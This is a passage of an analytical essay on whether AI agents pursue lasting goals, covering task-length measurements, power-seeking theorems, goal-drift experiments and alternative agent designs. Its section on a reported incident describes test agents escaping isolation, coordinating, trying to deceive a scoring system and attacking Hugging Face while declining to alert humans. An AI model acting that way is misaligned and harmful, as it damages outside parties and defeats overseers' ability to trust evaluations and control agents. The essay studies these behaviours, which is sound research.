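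This might mean that agents get worse as they work, or only that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty. Zhao's test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data can't confirm this because each task comes in only one length.

Controlled experiments can vary the length of a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a synthetic task with many simple steps, along with the plan and knowledge they needed, to test only how well they carried it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. The title refers to how progress looks small on short tests, even though a small gain in accuracy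 per step can make much longer tasks possible, as in the earlier 100-step example.

Accumulating errors can therefore explain why an agent fails at tasks of a particular length today. They would be a lasting limit only if something kept the error rate from falling further or kept agents from noticing and repairing mistakes. METR's series shows no sign of either within the range its tasks can measure.

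### Work without a clear score

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* rejected the conclusion many readers drew from the first results in 2025, that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a figure for software doesn't carry over to other work.

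OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. People had to step in, or the work failed, in more than half of the shorter tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

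On METR's suite, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of three-hour tasks, so 46% on OpenAI's tasks looks low. Part of the difference may come from how the hours are measured. METR times people who are new to a project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own staff, a three-hour task there could take METR's contractors most of a working week.

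Naam, a critic of short forecasts, thinks the difference goes well beyond this. He estimates 80%-success horizons of about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

However, the 80% level is hard to reach in real work, because requests can be too vague or impossible to complete. If 10% of requests are like that, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%, and if 20% are, it has to complete every one. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such requests, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. OpenAI's agents also did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that progress isn't slow.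 But the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that employees may have changed what they hand over as the models improved, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated, in a report published on 5 November, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. But the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that it may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff said their research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, and less through fully autonomous work. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should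 they be?* (2026) points out.

Open-ended research leaves more for the agent to decide. METR had six models attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 trying to improve on a record that was already highly optimised. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work should yield about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Newer models may do better. METR (2026) included a low-budget version of the speedrun when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

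Judgement was also the weak point in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were clearly below it. The two findings about evaluation design are hard to reconcile unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved at a task with no answer key, though they are still far worse at it than at coding.

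Results on ordinary computer work fall in between. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own scores for GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a multi-step workflow.

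A highly agentic system also has to cope with unfamiliar settings, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this more directly. It puts an agent in a game-like world without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these worlds. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep that reasoning. Testing a model in the wrong scaffold could therefore make it look less capable than it is. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that its worlds are closed and have fixed rules, unlike most workplaces.

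### Task length and goals

These results mostly measure capability. Soares argues that long tasks require wanting something, but his argument assumes that the system keeps meeting obstacles and returning to the same target. Some of METR's tasks are like that, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault. But an agent that writes a program in one attempt may meet no obstacles, even if the program counts as an eight-hour task because a person would need that long to write it by trial and error.

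Even when an agent persists through many setbacks on a long run, the source of its persistence is unclear. The scaffold may repeat the instructions at every step, or the test may keep returning error messages until the program works. An agent that fixes each error as it appears can finish without representing the final result. Evaluators would have to change the situation to tell a goal from a habit, as with the game-playing agent that collected useless keys.

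## Testing whether agents keep to one aim

An agent can work for a long time without pursuing a single goal. It may start on the user's request, move to a side task and end up doing something else. Such an agent would not be highly agentic, because the working definition requires a disposition to pursue a goal. According to an old theoretical argument, more capable systems should become more consistent, but some recent experiments suggest otherwise.

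### Whether inconsistency gets punished

Suppose an agent that buys office equipment prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a laptop for one it prefers. It starts with laptop A, and a dealer offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent accepts each time, so it ends up with the laptop it started with and $3 less. The dealer can then repeat the offers. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

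In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved more generally that if an agent's preferences between gambles contain no such cycles and meet a few other conditions, it behaves as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the gamble with the highest expected score. On this basis, some AI safety researchers expect capable systems to act more and more as if they were maximizing something, since any other behaviour wastes resources. RL seems to provide a mechanism, because an agent that wastes money in training gets a lower return, and the updates make the wasteful behaviour less likely.

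This pressure exists only when training includes situations that expose the inconsistency. If no dealer ever offers the three swaps, the agent loses nothing by having the cycle, so training does not select against it.

A deeper objection is that coherence alone implies no particular goal. The buyer looks foolish because we assume it cares about laptops and money. If it enjoys swapping, it got three swaps for $3 and nobody exploited it. As with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, any behaviour, even a rock's, looks coherent if "do exactly what it does" counts as a goal.

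The coherence argument therefore needs an assumption about what the agent cares about. Training partly supplies one for a coding agent, because the reward depends on whether the program works. We can reasonably expect training to remove habits that waste effort on coding tasks. But the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to have a single aim in everything else it does.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

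A family of theorems deals with how an agent will pursue a goal, if it has one. They are about *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's claim that certain means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, help with so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

A simplified example shows the idea behind the best-known theorem, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An office robot can either shut down, which is a final outcome, or stay on and then collect cans, tidy desks or guard the door. These four outcomes have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and we assume the robot always heads for the highest. Shutting down has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the robot stays on in the other 18, or three quarters. Each order that makes shutting down best can be turned into three that make staying on best, by swapping the reward for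 shutting down with that of each other outcome in turn. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the robot would stay on in 99% of cases.

This robot stays on because more of the possible goals require it, not because anyone gave it a desire to survive. But the example counts every order of rewards equally and assumes the robot always makes the best choice. An engineer who wants the robot to shut down can give that outcome the reward of 4, and the theorem doesn't imply that the engineer will fail.

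An earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions to maximize its total score across them. If its score doesn't depend on what happens in some region, the agent will drain that region whenever the resources would raise its score elsewhere. The worry is that people live in such a region.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals (*Goal Realization*), that many agents would actually pursue it (*Goal Pursuit*), and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently (*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*). As an example, he explains that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could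 get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law.

He makes five objections to the theorems, though not every theorem faces all of them:

- They often prove something other than what the argument needs, such as that agents will keep their options open.
- They treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple forms of RL that capture only part of human thinking.
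- They assume almost nothing about the designers, whose choices affect which goals a system gets.
- Some of the threats they model have simple technical fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements.

The objection about designers seems the strongest to me, and it applies directly to the robot. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about designers, Goal Pursuit holds for only a few things, such as preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. A defender of the theorems could reply that designers don't fully control the result. The game-playing agent that collected useless keys had learned something its designers never chose, so counting many possible goals is a rough way to represent our ignorance. This makes the theorems a reason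 for caution, but a count of possible rewards still isn't a probability.

Turner's later work also weakens the link between the theorem and trained systems. The theorem is about the policy that would score highest, but he argues in his essay on reward that training need not produce a policy that tries to score highly. In his second objection, Thorstad points out that success on a simple RL task may require a complex internal structure. He doesn't pursue the implication, but this is a reason to expect more from RL than the simple models suggest.

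These disputes matter more for whether an agent is dangerous than for how agentic it is. An agent with moral scruples can still run a company for a year. The theorems derive what follows from an assumed goal, so we need experiments to find out whether trained systems keep to a goal at all.

### Whether mistakes have a direction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its errors with a standard formula:

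error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes show no pattern scores 1.

On coding tasks, the researchers checked which tests the model's program passed. Suppose it passes one test in 30% of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.7. The average result is 0.7 below a pass, so bias² is 0.49, and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, or 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3. On a single test, it always equals the pass rate.

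The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run.

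Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but seemed less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

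Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, that gives some support to people who doubt that RL can produce strongly agentic systems. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise while the amount of random error falls. If a model's error falls from 40% to 4% while the random share grows from half to 80%, its random error falls from 20 percentage points to about 3. Such a model would keep to a task much better despite its higher error-incoherence.

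A consistent mistake doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal either. A model that never passes a test because it doesn't know the programming language has an error-incoherence of 0, meaning none of its error is random, and so does a model that sabotages the program every time. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, only about a sixth of its error was random, assuming it succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed. The rest was consistent, most likely because the tasks were too hard for it.

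Long reasoning may also be a result of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers helped much more, cutting the variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaving the bias unchanged. If half of a model's error is random, averaging 32 answers reduces the random share to about 3% of the remaining error. An agent can't do this with an email it has already sent, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, but it can often check a plan several times before acting.

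Hägele and colleagues also argue that, among all the systems that could change over time, those that optimize one fixed thing are extremely rare. Systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, yet training finds them. The important questions are how hard developers push for consistency and whether the tasks reward it. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly specified rewards. They worry that, as models become more capable, consistent pursuit of what the training wrongly rewarded would make up most of the remaining error.

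### Holding a goal under pressure

Researchers can also test consistency by giving an agent a goal and trying to persuade it to pursue another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either making profits or reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and no stock served both. During the run, the model received news articles and emails from shareholders that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score compared the model's purchases with those in a run without pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% with it, would score 0.2.

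The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most. When the instructions stated the emissions goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Much of the drift may therefore have come from how the models understood the job. A human manager whose shareholders kept asking for cleaner investments might reasonably buy some without having lost track of the original goal.

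Messages also caused more drift when they appealed to values that developers train into models. For example, an email about helping pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand. The agents seem to have several aims rather than none, and the one in their instructions seems not always to be the strongest.

Models had more trouble when they had to change course. In another version, the instructions told the model to pursue profits first, as a temporary means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell a few of the stocks it held from the first phase. Most models were better at not buying more of the wrong stocks than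 at selling the ones they already had.

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why the models drifted. When they replaced the first phase with an equally long block of one repeated token, drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. If this explanation is right, it also casts doubt on the results in which models kept to their goal. A model that buys profitable stocks for 30 quarters may be copying what it did in the first quarter rather than pursuing profit.

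*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With strongly worded instructions, all the newer models held the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 steps before a newer model took over. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

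In a harder takeover, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 eliminated its drift within ten steps in every run. The other models generally put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. They could state the goal and still leave the fund only partly converted, which would be a serious failing in an agent that takes over a project from another.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions halfway through a run, without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. The drift score counts this as a failure, but an agent with a strong goal of its own might do the same. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. A model that follows its current instructions is easier to control, and Menon and colleagues point out that models resistant to drift could be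 harder to correct.

Their second environment was an emergency room where the model had to put insured patients first, even though critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Taking over from a drifting model had different effects there. This is unsurprising, because training to avoid harm can itself lead a model to abandon this goal. Drift tests measure how well a model follows its instructions, so they can't distinguish weak adherence to the assigned goal from strong adherence to another one.

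Everitt and colleagues, whose measure of unused ability avoids part of this problem, also tested persistence. In one task, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height, and it could then rebuild or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on goal-directedness elsewhere also tended to rebuild more. In another task, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their building plans about as well in this task, where building was only one part, as when building was the whole task.

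Even in early 2025, some models could keep to a plan through interruptions, at least in tasks that lasted a few minutes and involved a few blocks. The same models sometimes stopped early on tasks that required patience. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training models to give short answers may have conflicted with the goal in the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter also lowered its performance. Weak pursuit of an assigned goal can therefore result from training or from the prompt, and developers who want more persistence can presumably train for it.

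### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger case arose by accident. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

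Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The main exchange began on the evening of 8 July. The attack grew rapidly on 11 July, and most of the agents involved stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

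ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken using the intended flaw. Agents assigned such programs looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the secret strings without breaking the programs. But they believed that the scoring system would check the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they began a long effort to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check the record, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

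Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
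| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are only a rough guide because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications, and it was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warn that it often took on the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

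This behaviour is hard to describe as a hot mess, because hundreds of agents worked on one problem for days, divided the work and tried other approaches when one failed. There was also plenty of confusion. Many agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful, and some got in one another's way. But they also corrected one another. When one agent announced a pattern in some system failures, others quickly showed that it was wrong. A group that checks its members' work may gain something like the benefit of averaging many answers, which removes random errors but leaves shared ones. The agents' checks did not remove their mistaken belief about the scorer, which was a shared error.

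A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This fits most of the evidence. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack turned up nothing that helped with the scorer, although many agents had also stopped running by then. An agent that wanted access to computers for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

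The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is not what they had been asked to achieve. The instructions said that an agent had to use the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else, and the agents discussed this rule at length. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, they consistently pursued a badly specified target.

A wish to pass doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One that already expected to be disqualified wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, near the end of its allotted run, sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then coordinated much of the work. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they gave so much weight to requests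 from other agents. The agents may also have copied one another. More than 90% of those active in the exchange during the attack joined in, and the newer models in Menon and colleagues' experiment also tended to continue whatever an earlier agent had been doing.

The effort therefore outlasted some of the agents in it, and no single agent needed a goal that extended beyond its own run. The best evidence of a lasting goal would be that these agents pursued the same aim in an unrelated task. The investigation found no evidence of this, but didn't rule it out, because it covered one incident and didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

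The incident also bears on Thorstad's argument. About two thirds of the agents sampled wanted infrastructure or credentials useful for many purposes, which is Goal Pursuit on a small scale but nowhere near Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The evidence on morality is less reassuring. Thorstad is right that we can't assume AI systems lack moral understanding, since many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences. Far more often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

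Most plausibly, the agents pursued a passing score far too zealously and acquired some shared aims along the way, but had no goals that lasted beyond the test. They still showed a high degree of agency under the working definition, because they made their own plans in an unfamiliar situation and kept going for days despite repeated failures, with no human directing them. The small experiments on drift and block-building gave little reason to expect persistence on this scale.

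About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that the investigators call "highly persistent" and that OpenAI said it never intended to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish this because the effect of training was outside the scope of their inquiry and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the model.

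## Checking other ways to build an agent

If RL stopped improving agents next year because rewards provided too little information, developers could still build agents in other ways, some of which need little or no RL. A limit on RL would prevent highly agentic systems only if something also stopped these alternatives.

### A predictor in a loop

The simplest alternative starts with a model that has only learned to predict text. The model isn't pursuing a goal, but someone can write one into its input, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The model then outputs roughly what a person with that goal would have written. A scaffold carries out the action in the output, adds the result to the input and prompts the model for the next action.

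In 2023 a program called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it acted as an agent. According to *On AutoGPT*, the model listed tasks, ranked them and carried them out, using plug-ins to browse the web. It kept notes in an external memory and could correct itself or add tasks along the way. Building such a loop took little skill, and one investor made a similar program by having GPT-4 write the code.

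The agents themselves worked badly. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes how they repeated the same subtask, or invented a step and got stuck because they had little outside feedback. The same model made the plan, carried it out and judged the result, so a mistake in its notes could mislead it from then on. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new challenges. The agents completed only the easiest. The researchers expected that fine-tuning the same models could produce much more competent agents, even if it didn't target those tasks.

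Later results suggest that the models had been the main problem. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours using ReAct, a scaffold simpler than AutoGPT in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) then tested whether commercial coding scaffolds would do better. Claude Code, which can start helper agents and prompts the model to keep to-do lists, beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, which is practically a tie. OpenAI's Codex did no better with GPT-5 than METR's own scaffold. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, though there was no user to reply. Companies design these products for users who check in often, so testing without users may put the products at a disadvantage.

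Other comparisons disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on its scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. These ranges suggest that better models depend less on the scaffold. But Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern for general assistant tasks and didn't find it. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst of three scaffolds, a larger gap than the smaller Claude models showed. That figure excludes runs disrupted by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace also ran the models without extended reasoning, so the better scaffolds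 may have supplied planning that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

Memory aids don't always improve long runs either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gave ten models a scratchpad for long tasks, which helped none of them and hurt six. In 12-hour runs, *EdgeBench* (2026) often got better results from a scaffold that repeatedly restarted the agent with an empty context and had it read a progress file. A judge's feedback went into that file after each round. This feedback may explain the difference, since a scratchpad contains only what the model itself wrote.

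Researchers can measure what RL adds by keeping the scaffold the same. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained one Qwen model with RL in three coding scaffolds, and its SWE-bench Verified score rose by about 6 to 9 points in each. Switching to the next generation of the base model added only 1 to 3.4 points.

However, imitation can produce similar gains. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 39.0% on the same benchmark after more than 100 rounds of RL. It also lists scores of 20.6% to 40.2% for agents that other teams trained with help from a stronger model. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), RL raised a model's score from 9.4% to 22.4%, while fine-tuning on selected successful attempts raised it to 20.8%. Selecting those attempts still requires a pass-or-fail signal, and copying a stronger model requires one to exist. Imitation could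 therefore spread agent skills cheaply even if RL stalled, but it is less clear that it could improve them much further.

A scaffold can also do so much of the planning that the result is barely an agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) notes that a detailed scaffold can improve performance while reducing autonomy, because the model is then tested on whether it can carry out and adapt someone else's method. The working definition requires a highly agentic system to plan its own steps, so a script that leads a model through a month of work wouldn't meet it, but a bare loop around a model that makes its own plans could.

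### Planning with a learned world model

A system can also learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, and use this *world model* to compare plans before acting. The can-collecting robot might learn that recharging fills its battery and that searching on a full battery brings in three cans. It could work out from this that recharging and then searching twice is better than waiting, even if it had never tried that sequence. An owner who wanted bottles instead of cans could change the scores and leave the rest of the world model alone.

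Such a system has a goal in the demanding sense that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann proposed, because it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. Researchers have had trouble confirming that language models do this internally, but this system is designed to do it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a system of this kind in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its world model predicts abstract features of a situation instead of every pixel. A second component scores how undesirable each predicted result is, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total score. It takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. In 2025 a team at Meta, where LeCun then worked, trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects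 in laboratories it hadn't seen before. These tasks are very short compared with running a project. LeCun's design would handle longer ones by planning at several levels of detail, which is still largely unsolved.

The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use RL inside a learned world model. Each program predicts short sequences of events, typically about 15 steps, and trains its policy on them. A critic, the kind of second network described earlier, estimates the rewards after those steps. One version learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires many steps, without any human examples. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone and then collected diamonds in a small fraction of its attempts at the real game. Dreamer still depends on rewards, but a failure is much less of a setback in a predicted sequence than in a real attempt. The world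 model also learns from everything the program observes, so Ord's limit of one bit per attempt applies to a much smaller part of what the system has to learn.

The difficulty is getting a good enough world model. Bengio and colleagues observe that planning with a model works best in games and simulations, where the rules are given, and has generally been less successful where the system must learn them. Searching over plans amplifies the effect of errors in the model. Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans, each worth 5 points, and its predictions are typically off by about a point. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 8.2 points, because the search picks the most over-optimistic prediction. Replanning after each step limits the damage, unless the first step is the harmful one.

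The number of plans also grows quickly. With three possible actions per step, there are 59,049 plans of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty, so a planner has to learn which ones are worth considering.

### Learning that never stops

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, want agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Steven Byrnes quotes their plan at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would compute a reward from their heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would adjust that network over time. Silver and Sutton suggest that even one such signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching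 a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills.

This is still RL, so the limits on what reward can teach still apply. It could ease them because a heart-rate monitor gives continual feedback, while a coding test gives one result at the end. Training would also continue after release, so the agent could learn a particular job while doing it.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably work like this, and that it will resemble MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, more than today's language models. He also regards the brain as an RL system, in which a learned value function judges plans before the person acts on them and reward corrects that function afterwards. Its judgments can differ from the reward. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be rewarding, and some addicts take medicine that blocks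 its effect. An AI built this way could likewise keep later rewards from changing what it currently values. Byrnes has no doubt that such an AI would be an agent, but he objects to Silver and Sutton that nobody knows how to make it care about people.

If he is right about the brain, people are highly agentic RL systems, so no limit on agency can apply to RL in general. The comparison is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to build one, because the brain's structure and reward function evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers don't know how to copy either.

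Engineers also have problems that brains mostly avoid. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and an agent that learns in the real world can do damage while it experiments. Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes in games and other fields where a program can check the result. This limited range might reflect a lack of effort as much as difficulty, since Byrnes says more than 90% of researchers in AI safety, his own field, concentrate on language models, as do those in AI generally.

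### Groups of models

Several models can also share a task that none of them would handle well alone. In ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), a system called Albert uses three roles in a loop to work out the laws of a test world. An explorer makes the first observations with laboratory tools, a theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a director chooses which hypothesis to test next. The roles share a log of all events and a store of what they have learned, so the project can continue even if the model in each role stops after a single step.

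Starace tested a similar group, in which one model took the roles of planner, actor and rater. This group beat the simple loop on the harder tasks with Claude models, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Scaffolds with a separate planning stage recovered from mistakes more often on these tasks and made fewer tool calls. But the simple loop had a different set of web tools, which may explain some of the gap.

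A group can be more agentic than its members because tests of behaviour apply to the whole system. If the director fails to find a law and sends the explorer back with a new plan, the group has persisted through an obstacle, whether or not any member has a lasting goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that a group effort like this can also form without anyone designing it.

Groups of agents help most when the work can be divided. METR's time horizons cover tasks that can't easily be split, so adding more agents may do little to extend them. Agents also lose information when they hand work to each other. If each handover kept the project's aim intact 95% of the time, the aim would survive ten handovers about 60% of the time. A shared written goal reduces this loss, but some models in Menon and colleagues' experiment continued their predecessor's mistakes even though they could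 read the goal.

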